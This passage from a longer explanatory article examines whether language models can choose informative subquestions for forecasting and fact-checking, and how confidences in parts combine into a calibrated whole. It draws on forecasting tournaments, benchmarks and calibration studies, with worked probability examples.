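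Murphy notes that Cassi's system, like several of its rivals, receives the current market estimate in its prompt on market questions. On ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, Cassi's forecasts were not significantly better overall than a simple baseline that used no language model. The baseline repeated the market price where there was one and used historical frequencies for the other questions. Cassi has since improved its system, but a high score on market questions may still owe a good deal to the people who set the price.

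In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. That gap is like giving 70.9% rather than 70% to the outcome that happened. A year earlier the gap was 20 points, which is like giving it 70% rather than 57%.

Nine of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot. However, they had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus also chooses its professionals differently from the superforecasters in ForecastBench, so the two comparisons use different human standards. Together, the comparisons suggest that by mid-2026 the best AI systems were close to groups of top forecasters, but the spring tournament does not support the claim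 that a single bot was as good as a typical professional.

Neither ranking shows how much subquestions contributed. Cassi's bot came sixth among the bots in the Metaculus tournament. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research tools in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Its builder's public description does not mention subquestions.

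## Can a model choose useful subquestions?

The forecasting experiments scored only final forecasts, so they don't show whether the models asked good subquestions. A subquestion is useful if its answer could change the final judgment and the model can answer it better than the original question.

### The value of an answer

Value of information is the expected improvement in a forecast's score from learning the answer to a subquestion. Suppose a forecaster gives the Clean Rivers Bill a 0.40 chance of becoming law and wonders whether the largest opposition party will support it. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 0.70 if the party supports the bill and lower it to 0.20 if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent only if the forecaster also gives the party a 0.40 chance of supporting the bill, since 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.40.

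If a forecast p is calibrated, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). The expected scores before and after learning the answer are therefore

Before: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

After: 0.40 × (0.70 × 0.30) + 0.60 × (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.18

The answer is worth 0.06. If another subquestion is equally likely to be answered yes or no, and a yes would move the forecast to 0.42 and a no to 0.38, its answer is worth 0.0004, or 1/150 as much. Asking about a dramatic event can also be worth little if the event is unlikely. If the prime minister has a 2% chance of threatening to resign over the bill, and the threat would raise the forecast to 0.95, finding out whether it will happen is worth only about 0.006.

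These figures assume that the forecaster learns the true answer. Suppose the opposition party has already decided and a model searches the news for its position. The table shows the expected Brier score when the model sometimes gets the position wrong, equally often in either direction. Without the subquestion, the score is 0.240.

| How often the sub-answer is right | Model allows for its own errors | Model treats the sub-answer as certain |
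|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 80% | 0.219 | 0.230 |
| 70% | 0.231 | 0.255 |

If a model answers a subquestion correctly 70% of the time but treats its answer as certain, it would have forecast better without asking the subquestion. An informative subquestion can therefore make the forecast worse if it is too hard for the model.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts can produce informative subquestions when asked systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Interviewees named events that they considered at least 10% likely by a certain year and that would greatly change their estimate, usually upwards. They then assumed the event had happened and named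 another for a later year, forming a tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick forecasts, along with ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a smaller set for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters gave the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The probability of extinction if the event did not happen follows from the law of total probability.

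McCaslin and colleagues measured the value of information with a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The uncertainty in a forecast p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty ranges from zero bits for a certain outcome to one bit for an even chance. In the opposition-party example, the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty from 0.97 bits to 0.79, a reduction of 0.19 bits, or 19% of the original uncertainty. The researchers report this percentage because the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average. A forecast that low has about 0.025 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect subquestion would seem nearly worthless if measured in bits.

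For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table shows the top three questions from the interviews and the top two from the platforms.

| Question | Source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, housing or similar? | Interviews | 3.55% |
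| Does revenue from deep learning reach a set level? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Does OpenAI announce that it has solved superintelligence alignment? | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Does a machine pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Platforms | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those due later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

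The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. The researchers chose most of the 13 questions for their high ratings, which came partly from the same eight people, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. The platform questions also weren't written to predict extinction. With so few raters, one person who expected a large update could greatly raise a question's average. The superforecasters also only said how much they would change their minds, so nobody will know whether they do until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

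Even people who knew the subject found it hard to choose good subquestions. As a check, the researchers randomly kept two of the questions that both groups of raters had put in the bottom half. In the main survey, experts rated one of these second among the seven questions due by 2030 that they assessed. The interviewers also noticed that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events instead of likelier ones that would change their estimates less. They thought their own interviewing technique may have encouraged this.

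### Subquestions written by models

McCaslin and colleagues suggested using language models to make the process cheaper. Models can now write clear questions, and Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions their agents wrote were verifiable and unambiguous. It is harder for a model to tell which clear questions will be informative.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can choose useful subquestions, using 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question, eight models each received up to ten news articles and wrote one subquestion that should resolve within a window of up to 30 days. Another model later found the subquestion's answer and the time it became known. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

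Only one answer to each subquestion comes true, so nobody can observe how the market would have reacted to the other. The researchers get around this by scoring each price change from p to p′ as

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

In the opposition-party example, a yes answer scores 0.265 bits and a no answer scores 0.132. The average of the two scores, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.185 bits, which equals the value of information calculated from the uncertainties. A single score is weak evidence of how informative one subquestion is, but averaging the scores over many subquestions gives an estimate of how informative a model's questions are.

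| Source of the subquestion | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| The largest price change, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

For a forecast of 40%, 0.016 bits is a rise of about seven percentage points and 0.007 bits is a rise of about five, so the best model's subquestions coincided with only slightly more news than a random moment did. Only the top three models in the table did significantly better than chance. The hindsight score is not a realistic target, because some large price changes come from events nobody could have foreseen.

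One of the market questions was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models asked about the arrest or charging of a suspect, or something close to it. When the French authorities announced two arrests, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, which scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had moved, and scored 0.002 bits.

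Dai and colleagues use this case to show that the exact wording of a subquestion matters, but it also shows a weakness of the measure. A forecaster who learned in advance that a suspect would be charged would also know there would be an arrest, so DeepSeek's question was about as informative as the others. The method has a similar problem with the 64% of subquestions that resolved no because nothing happened by the deadline. Traders may gradually lower the price as a deadline approaches, leaving little change to measure at the end. The scores probably understate how informative the models' subquestions could be to a forecaster.

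A second test avoids this problem. Three smaller models forecast the market questions with and without a subquestion and its eventual answer. With Claude Opus 4.6's subquestions, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's subquestions improved the score only modestly. Many were about announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence about the outcome.

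The gain of 0.022 came from knowing the actual answer to one subquestion in advance. In the FutureSearch experiment, where the models could only estimate the sub-answers, going from three to five subquestions produced a gain of 0.009.

Across the eight models, subquestion quality had a correlation of 0.90 with general ability. Newer models may therefore ask better subquestions, but this experiment can't test them because their training data may include the events.

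### Decomposing only the doubtful answers

Decomposition can also make a model abandon a correct answer. In *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) measured this with small models that answered questions about pictures. They counted a subquestion as good if it led the model to the right answer, so they recorded both the errors that decomposition corrected and the errors it caused.

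The researchers first used subquestions written by people, such as "What is the color of the banana?" for "Can I eat this banana?" One model's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 88.6% when it also received the correct sub-answers, but only to 84.0% when it had to answer the subquestions itself. About half the benefit therefore depended on having correct sub-answers. When the researchers scrambled the words of the subquestions and correct sub-answers, accuracy was still 84.9%, so much of the benefit may have come from keywords.

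The results were worse when the models wrote the subquestions. On a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the largest model answered 53% correctly without help. Its own subquestions corrected 14.1% of its wrong answers but spoiled 26.4% of its right ones. The change in accuracy from decomposing every question was therefore

0.47 × 14.1 − 0.53 × 26.4 ≈ −7 percentage points

At these rates, decomposition helps only on questions that the model gets wrong more than 65% of the time. Khan and colleagues therefore proposed selective decomposition, in which the model answers directly and uses a subquestion only if its confidence is below a threshold. With the best threshold, the model reconsidered a quarter of the questions and gained 1.9 points. The researchers used the results to find that threshold, so one set in advance would probably produce a smaller gain.

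The largest gains came on tests where almost all of the models' first answers were wrong, so reconsidering them could spoil few correct ones. On one set of medical images, the largest model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% when it reconsidered 99% of its answers.

Higher accuracy after adding subquestions doesn't prove that the subquestions were useful. In one test, the larger model had to judge whether a caption described an image, and it scored 46.5%, worse than guessing. Adding subquestions from a tiny language model raised its accuracy by 22 points, although many of the subquestions were gibberish. Almost any change to the prompt might have helped. An experiment on subquestions should therefore compare them with irrelevant ones.

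### How finely to split a claim

Fact-checking provides more recent evidence on how far to split. Many automated fact-checkers divide a text into smaller claims, search for evidence on each, and combine the verdicts. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared several ways of splitting a text with checking it whole.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialized fact-checking models, and AlignScore is the weaker of the two.

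| Text and fact-checker | No splitting | Coarser splitting | Finer splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

The coarser method produced about three parts per Wikipedia claim and five per ChatGPT response, while the finer one produced about four and nine. The methods also differ in which statements they keep, so the number of parts may not explain the whole difference.

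Hu and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each split can distort the meaning and each search can return misleading evidence. Suppose splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy on clean evidence from 60% to 75%, and a strong checker's from 85% to 90%. If errors in searching and splitting then make 15% of otherwise correct verdicts wrong, compared with 5% for the unsplit claim, splitting raises the weak checker's overall accuracy from 57% to 64% but lowers the strong checker's from 81% to 77%.

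The researchers also varied the length of the text and the number of parts separately. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score of up to 1. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Other studies also found that splitting claims does not reliably help enough to justify the extra computation. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in performance for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialized checkers, with two to four times as much computation. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that subquestions made a model worse at checking numerical claims, because some of them concerned side issues and the model's reasoning drifted. When the model made several attempts at the whole claim, the attempts already covered different aspects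 of it, so splitting it added little.

The evidence for each part matters too. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims into parts raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the evidence for the whole claim beside every part made almost no difference. On another dataset, where the parts had no evidence of their own, F1 fell by about 0.07.

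### Missing, redundant, leading and harder subquestions

A missing subquestion is hard to notice because all the visible sub-answers can be correct. Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence in this way. One splitting method that Hu and colleagues tested keeps only statements it considers verifiable, and it tended to drop context. From a text about a Russian fighter aircraft, it kept the concerns about the engines but left out the conclusion that the aircraft's success would depend on its combat performance and other factors. Splitting too little can have the same effect. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that did not split statements with several parts and accepted them when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

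Redundant subquestions waste research and can distort the forecast. A yes about the opposition party's support raises the bill's probability of passing from 0.40 to 0.70, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. If the model also asks whether the party's leader will vote for the bill, and treats that yes as separate evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 0.89. The method with the finest splits in *Decomposition Dilemmas* produced many such repetitions. After a model checked those splits for errors and rewrote them, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0%.

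A **leading** subquestion favours one answer. For example, "Which objections could stop the bill?" brings up evidence against the bill and none for it. Even a neutral list of possibilities can affect probabilities through partition dependence, a bias towards giving each listed possibility the same probability. By default, the conditional-tree interviews asked for events that would raise the risk of extinction. The later survey corrected for this by also considering the forecast if each event did not happen.

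The subquestions that seem most informative are often hard to answer. For example, knowing whether both houses will have approved the bill by 20 December would nearly settle the forecast, but a model can hardly answer that better than the main question. A model can avoid this problem by comparing its confidence in its answer to the subquestion with its confidence in a direct answer to the main question, provided both confidence estimates are reliable.

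### Training models to ask better questions

Since 2025, researchers have tried to correct these failures with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and learns from a score for each. The difficulty is deciding how to score a subquestion.

One way to score subquestions is by their effect on the final answer. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split mathematics problems into subquestions, then gave these to a second model that tried each problem several times. The first model earned a reward if at least one attempt was correct. This test is lenient because even useless subquestions would earn the reward 83% of the time if the second model solves a problem 20% of the time unaided and gets eight attempts.

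Chen and colleagues then used the subquestions as hints while training another model, and gave it no hints in the final test. Training with specific hints made the model's first attempt more accurate. Training with more abstract hints raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed, probably because these hints left more room to try different approaches.

Other methods also reward particular qualities of the subquestions. *SubSearch* (2026) rewards a model for search queries that it can answer from the documents it finds, which targets harder subquestions, and for sets of queries that cover the original question, which targets missing ones. *ParallelSearch* (2025) rewards splitting a question into independent parts when the question has them and discourages splitting other questions. For fact-checking, *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025)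 argues that a fixed splitting rule works poorly when claims contain different amounts of information, so it adjusts the splitting to each claim.

Few of these experiments separate the benefit of subquestions from that of additional training. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (Amjith, 2026) does so by comparing two copies of a small model trained on the same 10,000 questions about photographs. One copy earned a reward for each correct answer, while the other earned it only if it also wrote at least one subquestion. Accuracy on 500 test questions was 46.8% before training, 51.6% with ordinary training and 52.2% with subquestions. The two trained models differed by only three correct answers, so nearly all the improvement came from the additional training.

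The model trained to ask subquestions also did worse on easy questions about geometric shapes, scoring 81.0% when it wrote subquestions and 97.6% when it answered directly. It had learned from the reward to ask subquestions every time, even when it didn't need them.

These training methods use problems with known answers, so a wrong final answer can count against the subquestions that led to it. Forecasts provide a weaker signal, because an unlikely outcome can make a good subquestion look bad. Market reactions like those Dai and colleagues measured would give faster feedback, but a random moment scores nearly half the best model's average. A model trained on single price changes would learn mostly from noise, so it would need a very large number of questions.

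## Does confidence in the parts give calibrated confidence in the whole?

A model can choose good subquestions, give each a calibrated probability and still get the whole wrong, because the final answer also depends on how the parts are related. Suppose the Clean Rivers Bill will become law on time if and only if four conditions hold: the governing coalition survives, the finance ministry accepts the cost, the environment committee finishes its report, and the upper house finds time for a debate. A model judges each condition by itself and gives it a 0.90 chance.

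If the conditions are independent, the bill's chance is 0.90⁴, or about 0.66. But perhaps the only real danger is a collapse of the coalition, which would stop everything else too. The four conditions then hold or fail together, and the bill's chance is 0.90. Or perhaps each condition would fail in different circumstances, never two at once. The four 10% chances of failure then add up to 40%, which leaves the bill a chance of 0.60. For n necessary conditions, the possible range is

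max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the lowest of p₁, …, pₙ

Small calibration errors in the parts add to the problem. The table shows the effect of assigning 0.90 to each condition when such conditions hold only 85% of the time.

| How the conditions are related | Whole, if each is 0.90 | Whole, if each is 0.85 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
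| Independent | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| All fail together | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A model that multiplies its confidence in each of four parts and reports 0.66 could be 26 percentage points too high or 19 too low, even though its confidence in each part is off by only five points.

Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions gives the exact probability that all of them hold, provided each probability is correct and assumes the earlier conditions hold. This is hard to achieve in long chains or across separate contexts. Errors can also spread without any multiplication. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes systems in which each agent passes its sub-answer and its confidence to the next. The next agent automatically acts on that confidence, so if it is miscalibrated, it can bias all the later work.

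### Four ways to combine the parts

A formula for combining confidences makes an assumption about how the parts are related, whether or not its user has thought about it.

| Rule | Assumption | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The conditions are independent, or each probability is conditional on the earlier ones | One event could stop all four conditions, so the product is 0.66 but the true chance is 0.90 |
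| Weakest link (the lowest probability) | Whenever any condition fails, the least likely one fails too | Ten independent conditions at 0.90 have a joint chance of 0.35, but the rule gives 0.90 |
| Average | The parts are equally good estimates of the same thing, and a high number always favours yes | Three conditions are at 0.99 and one is at 0.10, so the whole is at most 0.10, but the average is 0.77 |
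| Learned weights | New cases resemble the past cases used to fit the weights | The topic or the type of question changes |

Averaging the probabilities of necessary conditions is a poor way to estimate the probability that all of them hold. That probability is at most the lowest of the individual probabilities, and the average is at least the lowest, so the average can only be right or too high. The weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest probability as the estimate, always gives the highest value possible. Ought used a version of this rule to judge arguments.

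Averaging makes more sense when the numbers are separate opinions about one answer, but the result also depends on how much the evidence behind them overlaps. Suppose two agents start from even odds and each reaches 0.80. The average, 0.80, is right if they read the same article, but if their evidence is independent, the combined confidence should be 0.94. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) studied this in debates between two models. How well the final confidence separated right answers from wrong ones depended on pooling evidence from both models and from earlier rounds, while its calibration depended on correcting for dependence.

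### Ten subquestions for every case

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) give the fullest comparison of averaging and learned weights. They used three tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and PubMedQA asks biomedical questions. For each test, they wrote ten yes-or-no subquestions and had a model score every case on all ten, in separate calls. They used nine models, which gave 25 pairs of model and test after some exclusions.

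The learned weights came from logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit cases with known answers. It multiplies each sub-answer by its weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Sun and colleagues compared this method with asking the model once for its answer and confidence, and with asking the whole question in ten different wordings.

Learned weights gave much finer scores. When asked once, a typical model used only six distinct levels of confidence, and 58% of cases shared the most common one. With the learned weights, the median was 228 levels. Someone who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases, for example, and send the rest to a person may find no cut-off near 70% with only six levels. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking of cases worse in all six pairs tested.

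Finer scores did not usually rank cases better. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged across models, which measures how well the scores separate yes cases from no cases. Perfect separation would get 1, and random scores would get about 0.62 to 0.66 on these tests.

| Test | Asked once | Subquestions, averaged | Subquestions, learned weights | Ten wordings, learned weights |
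|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.930 | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.928 |
| MNLI | 0.917 | 0.462 | 0.912 | 0.945 |
| PubMedQA | 0.910 | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.890 |

Averaging failed on MNLI because high scores supported yes on some subquestions and no on others. Yes meant there that the second sentence did not follow from the first, but a high score for overlapping words or shared meaning suggested that it did. The regression corrected for this by giving those subquestions negative weights. Reversing their scores by hand before averaging recovered only part of the loss, because some subquestions also needed more weight than others.

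Even with learned weights, the subquestions beat asking once in only four of the 25 pairs. In the eight pairs where the model's direct accuracy was above 90%, they did worse in seven, and the average score fell from 0.963 to 0.885. Several weaker models also scored lower with subquestions, although another weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 0.799 to 0.905 on MNLI. GPT-4.1 mini had the largest loss, from 0.953 to 0.667 on PubMedQA. It scored 0.960 when asked the whole question in ten wordings, so the ten extra calls did not cause the loss.

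Two of the MNLI cases show that sensible weights can still produce a wrong answer. In both, the model had given yes a probability of 0.85, and its sub-answers were similar across the two cases. The learned weights lowered that probability to 0.09 in one case, which corrected a mistake, and to 0.13 in the other, where the model's original answer had been right.

The researchers used the same ten subquestions for every case in a test instead of having the model generate its own, so the results concern how the answers are recombined, not whether a model can choose good subquestions. If a model wrote new subquestions for each forecast, weights would also be hard to learn, because no past cases would have the same subquestions.

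### Confidence in claims and steps

Other methods split up the answer instead of the question. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a second model to divide each response into short factual claims. They scored each claim using the model's stated confidence or token probabilities, sometimes along with agreement between repeated replies, and then combined the scores. The table compares this method's expected calibration error with that of asking the model once for its confidence after step-by-step reasoning. TriviaQA is a trivia test, and TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions.

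| Model | TriviaQA, asked once | TriviaQA, by claim | TruthfulQA, asked once | TruthfulQA, by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.113 | 0.200 | 0.499 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.467 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.489 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.310 | 0.006 | 0.159 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.047 | 0.087 | 0.314 | 0.066 |

Scoring by claim beat asking once in five of the ten comparisons, so it is not reliably better. It did worse against temperature scaling, which uses past results to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. Scoring by claim was better in only one of those eight comparisons, GPT-4o on TriviaQA.

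GPT-4o's calibration error of 0.006 is less impressive than it looks, because the accompanying Brier score was 0.208, worse than the 0.163 for the uncorrected probability of its whole response. Scoring by claim improved calibration but made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o stated popular misconceptions with high confidence, and dividing a misconception into claims does not lower that confidence.

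Unlike a single number, confidence scores for each claim can show a reader which sentence to check, provided the model gives low confidence to the sentences that are wrong. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to give a confidence for each claim in its solutions to mathematics problems. They had no labels for the claims, so they combined the confidences into one number and scored that number against whether the final answer was correct.

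The combination rule affected what the model could learn. If the rule multiplies the confidences, ten claims at 80% each give the solution 11%, which may be calibrated for a solution that is usually wrong. The score then doesn't penalize the 80% figures, even if they are overconfident. Under the weakest-link rule, the solution's confidence equals that of its least certain claim, so the score trains the model to give the weakest step low confidence.

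On BeyondAIME, Wu and colleagues measured how much the ratio of correct to incorrect material rose when the model withheld or flagged what it was unsure about. The logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 for whole solutions and 0.183 for individual claims. If these are natural logarithms, the ratios rose by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest the model was better at recognizing a bad solution than at finding the bad step.

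A model's confidence in the steps can still help predict whether the whole answer is right. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested models with up to eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. Token probabilities averaged over the whole response were better calibrated than those of the final answer alone in every combination of model and test, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. A model that has made a mistake in its reasoning may write the resulting wrong answer with near certainty, while slightly lower probabilities in the earlier steps reflect its uncertainty.

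*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to judge whether each step was supported and consistent with the others. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that combine facts, adding these judgments to the confidence in the final answer reduced the calibration error to 0.011, compared with 0.020 for the best standard recalibration method without them. On StrategyQA, the error was 0.033 with the judgments and 0.031 with the best standard method. The method needs labelled answers, and some of its benefit probably comes from the larger model's knowledge.

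### Longer reasoning

A model that poses subquestions also writes more before it answers, and the evidence is mixed on whether the extra writing improves calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improves as the reasoning proceeds. Ordinary models also became better calibrated on two datasets when the prompt included three examples of slow, careful reasoning.

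In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found the opposite when they asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Giving the models more room to reason made them more overconfident. Reasoning models judged the experts' confidence correctly 48.7% of the time, while a system with search did so 89.3% of the time. That system may sometimes have found the experts' own ratings, but the result fits the forecasting experiments, where new information also helped more than added structure.

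*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, calibration error rose by seven points for o3-mini and by two for Claude. More reasoning can therefore make a model more confident in a wrong answer, but calibration may not have worsened overall, because the same rise in confidence would improve calibration on questions the model gets right.

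The studies may conflict partly because they compare different amounts of reasoning. Adding some reasoning where there was none seems to help, but going from some to a great deal can hurt, particularly when the model lacks the facts it needs. It also matters when the model is asked for its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards is about whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a type of problem in six attempts out of ten, 0.60 is a calibrated confidence before it starts. Afterwards, it should be more confident in its six right answers than in its four wrong ones.

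The number of parts also matters. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models that search repeatedly for the facts needed to answer a scientific question. As questions required more linked facts, several models more often stopped searching before they had enough evidence, GPT-5 most of all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely stopped too early, however many linked facts a question required.

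### Checking whether the numbers agree

A forecaster can check a set of probabilities for coherence before any of the events happen. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wrote ten such checks. One is the range for two necessary conditions. Another applies to a chain of three:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) = P(A, B and C)

Researchers asked models each question separately and counted a failure when the probabilities disagreed by about as much as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the three-part check on 30% of questions from forecasting platforms and 54% of questions written from news articles. A forecast built by chaining that model's answers would often have contradicted its direct forecast.

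More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. For the two-part version of the chain check, incoherence and Brier score had a correlation of 0.92 across the models. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters and that more capable models may be better at both. When they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy a check, the forecasts became more coherent on that check but not reliably more accurate.

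*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured coherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. In one example, a model gave a 0.4000 chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. Someone who buys the two separate bets for a total of 0.7833 and sells the combined bet for 0.8167 makes money whatever happens.

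Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit per unit staked varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, but large differences in coherence corresponded to small differences in accuracy.

The way Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions also mattered, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely. Its answers became more incoherent when they added questions about combinations of events, which a conjunctive chain also includes. The incoherence nearly vanished when they asked all 14 questions about a stock's next day together. Asking questions in separate contexts therefore has another drawback, because the model cannot make its answers consistent with one another. Random variation did not explain the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

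### Coherent and wrong

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, because the rules of probability limit how forecasts relate to each other but contain no information about the events being forecast. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. Answering 50% to everything also passes several consistency checks.

Making a set of forecasts coherent can make an individual forecast less accurate. Suppose a model gives the Clean Rivers Bill a 0.50 chance of becoming law by 30 November but only 0.40 by 31 December. The later deadline can't have the lower probability, and the smallest correction moves both numbers to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.30 and 0.40, this improves the November forecast but moves the December forecast away from the correct value. The sum of the squared errors still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025.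 A minimal correction of this type never increases the total squared error across the set, but it can increase the error on the one question a forecaster may care about.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026) tried to improve both coherence and accuracy by using the reasoning behind each forecast. For each main question, one model wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event or a set of alternative outcomes, or broader and narrower versions of the main question. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each one separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the forecasts. The researchers trained this smaller model to be accurate and coherent and to stay close to the original forecasts.

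On 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the measures of incoherence by 82% to 90%. The table shows the effects of changing the method, with negative numbers indicating improvements. Total errors occur when the probabilities of exhaustive outcomes don't add up to 100%, and order errors occur when a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one.

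| Method | Brier score | Total errors | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No training for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that makes forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
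| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Coherence and accuracy came largely from different parts of the method. Without the reasoning, incoherence still fell by about 80%, but the Brier score improved by less than 3%. Without the training for coherence, the forecasts were much less coherent but just as accurate.

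Reading forecasts of related questions also made no detectable difference to accuracy, compared with reading ten forecasts of the main question. This comparison comes close to providing the control group that the FutureSearch experiment lacked. However, most of the related questions were variations on the main one and were not chosen to bring in new evidence, as good informative subquestions should be.

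### Recalibrating the final probability

A simpler remedy is to leave the parts alone and correct the final number. Platt scaling does this with two constants, a and b, fitted to past forecasts and outcomes:

log odds of the new forecast = a × log odds of the old forecast + b

When b is zero, values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it. For example, the correction that moved Ben's forecasts from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.20 is Platt scaling with a of about 0.47. As long as a is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same. Like the subquestions at FutureSearch, Platt scaling can therefore improve calibration without improving discrimination.

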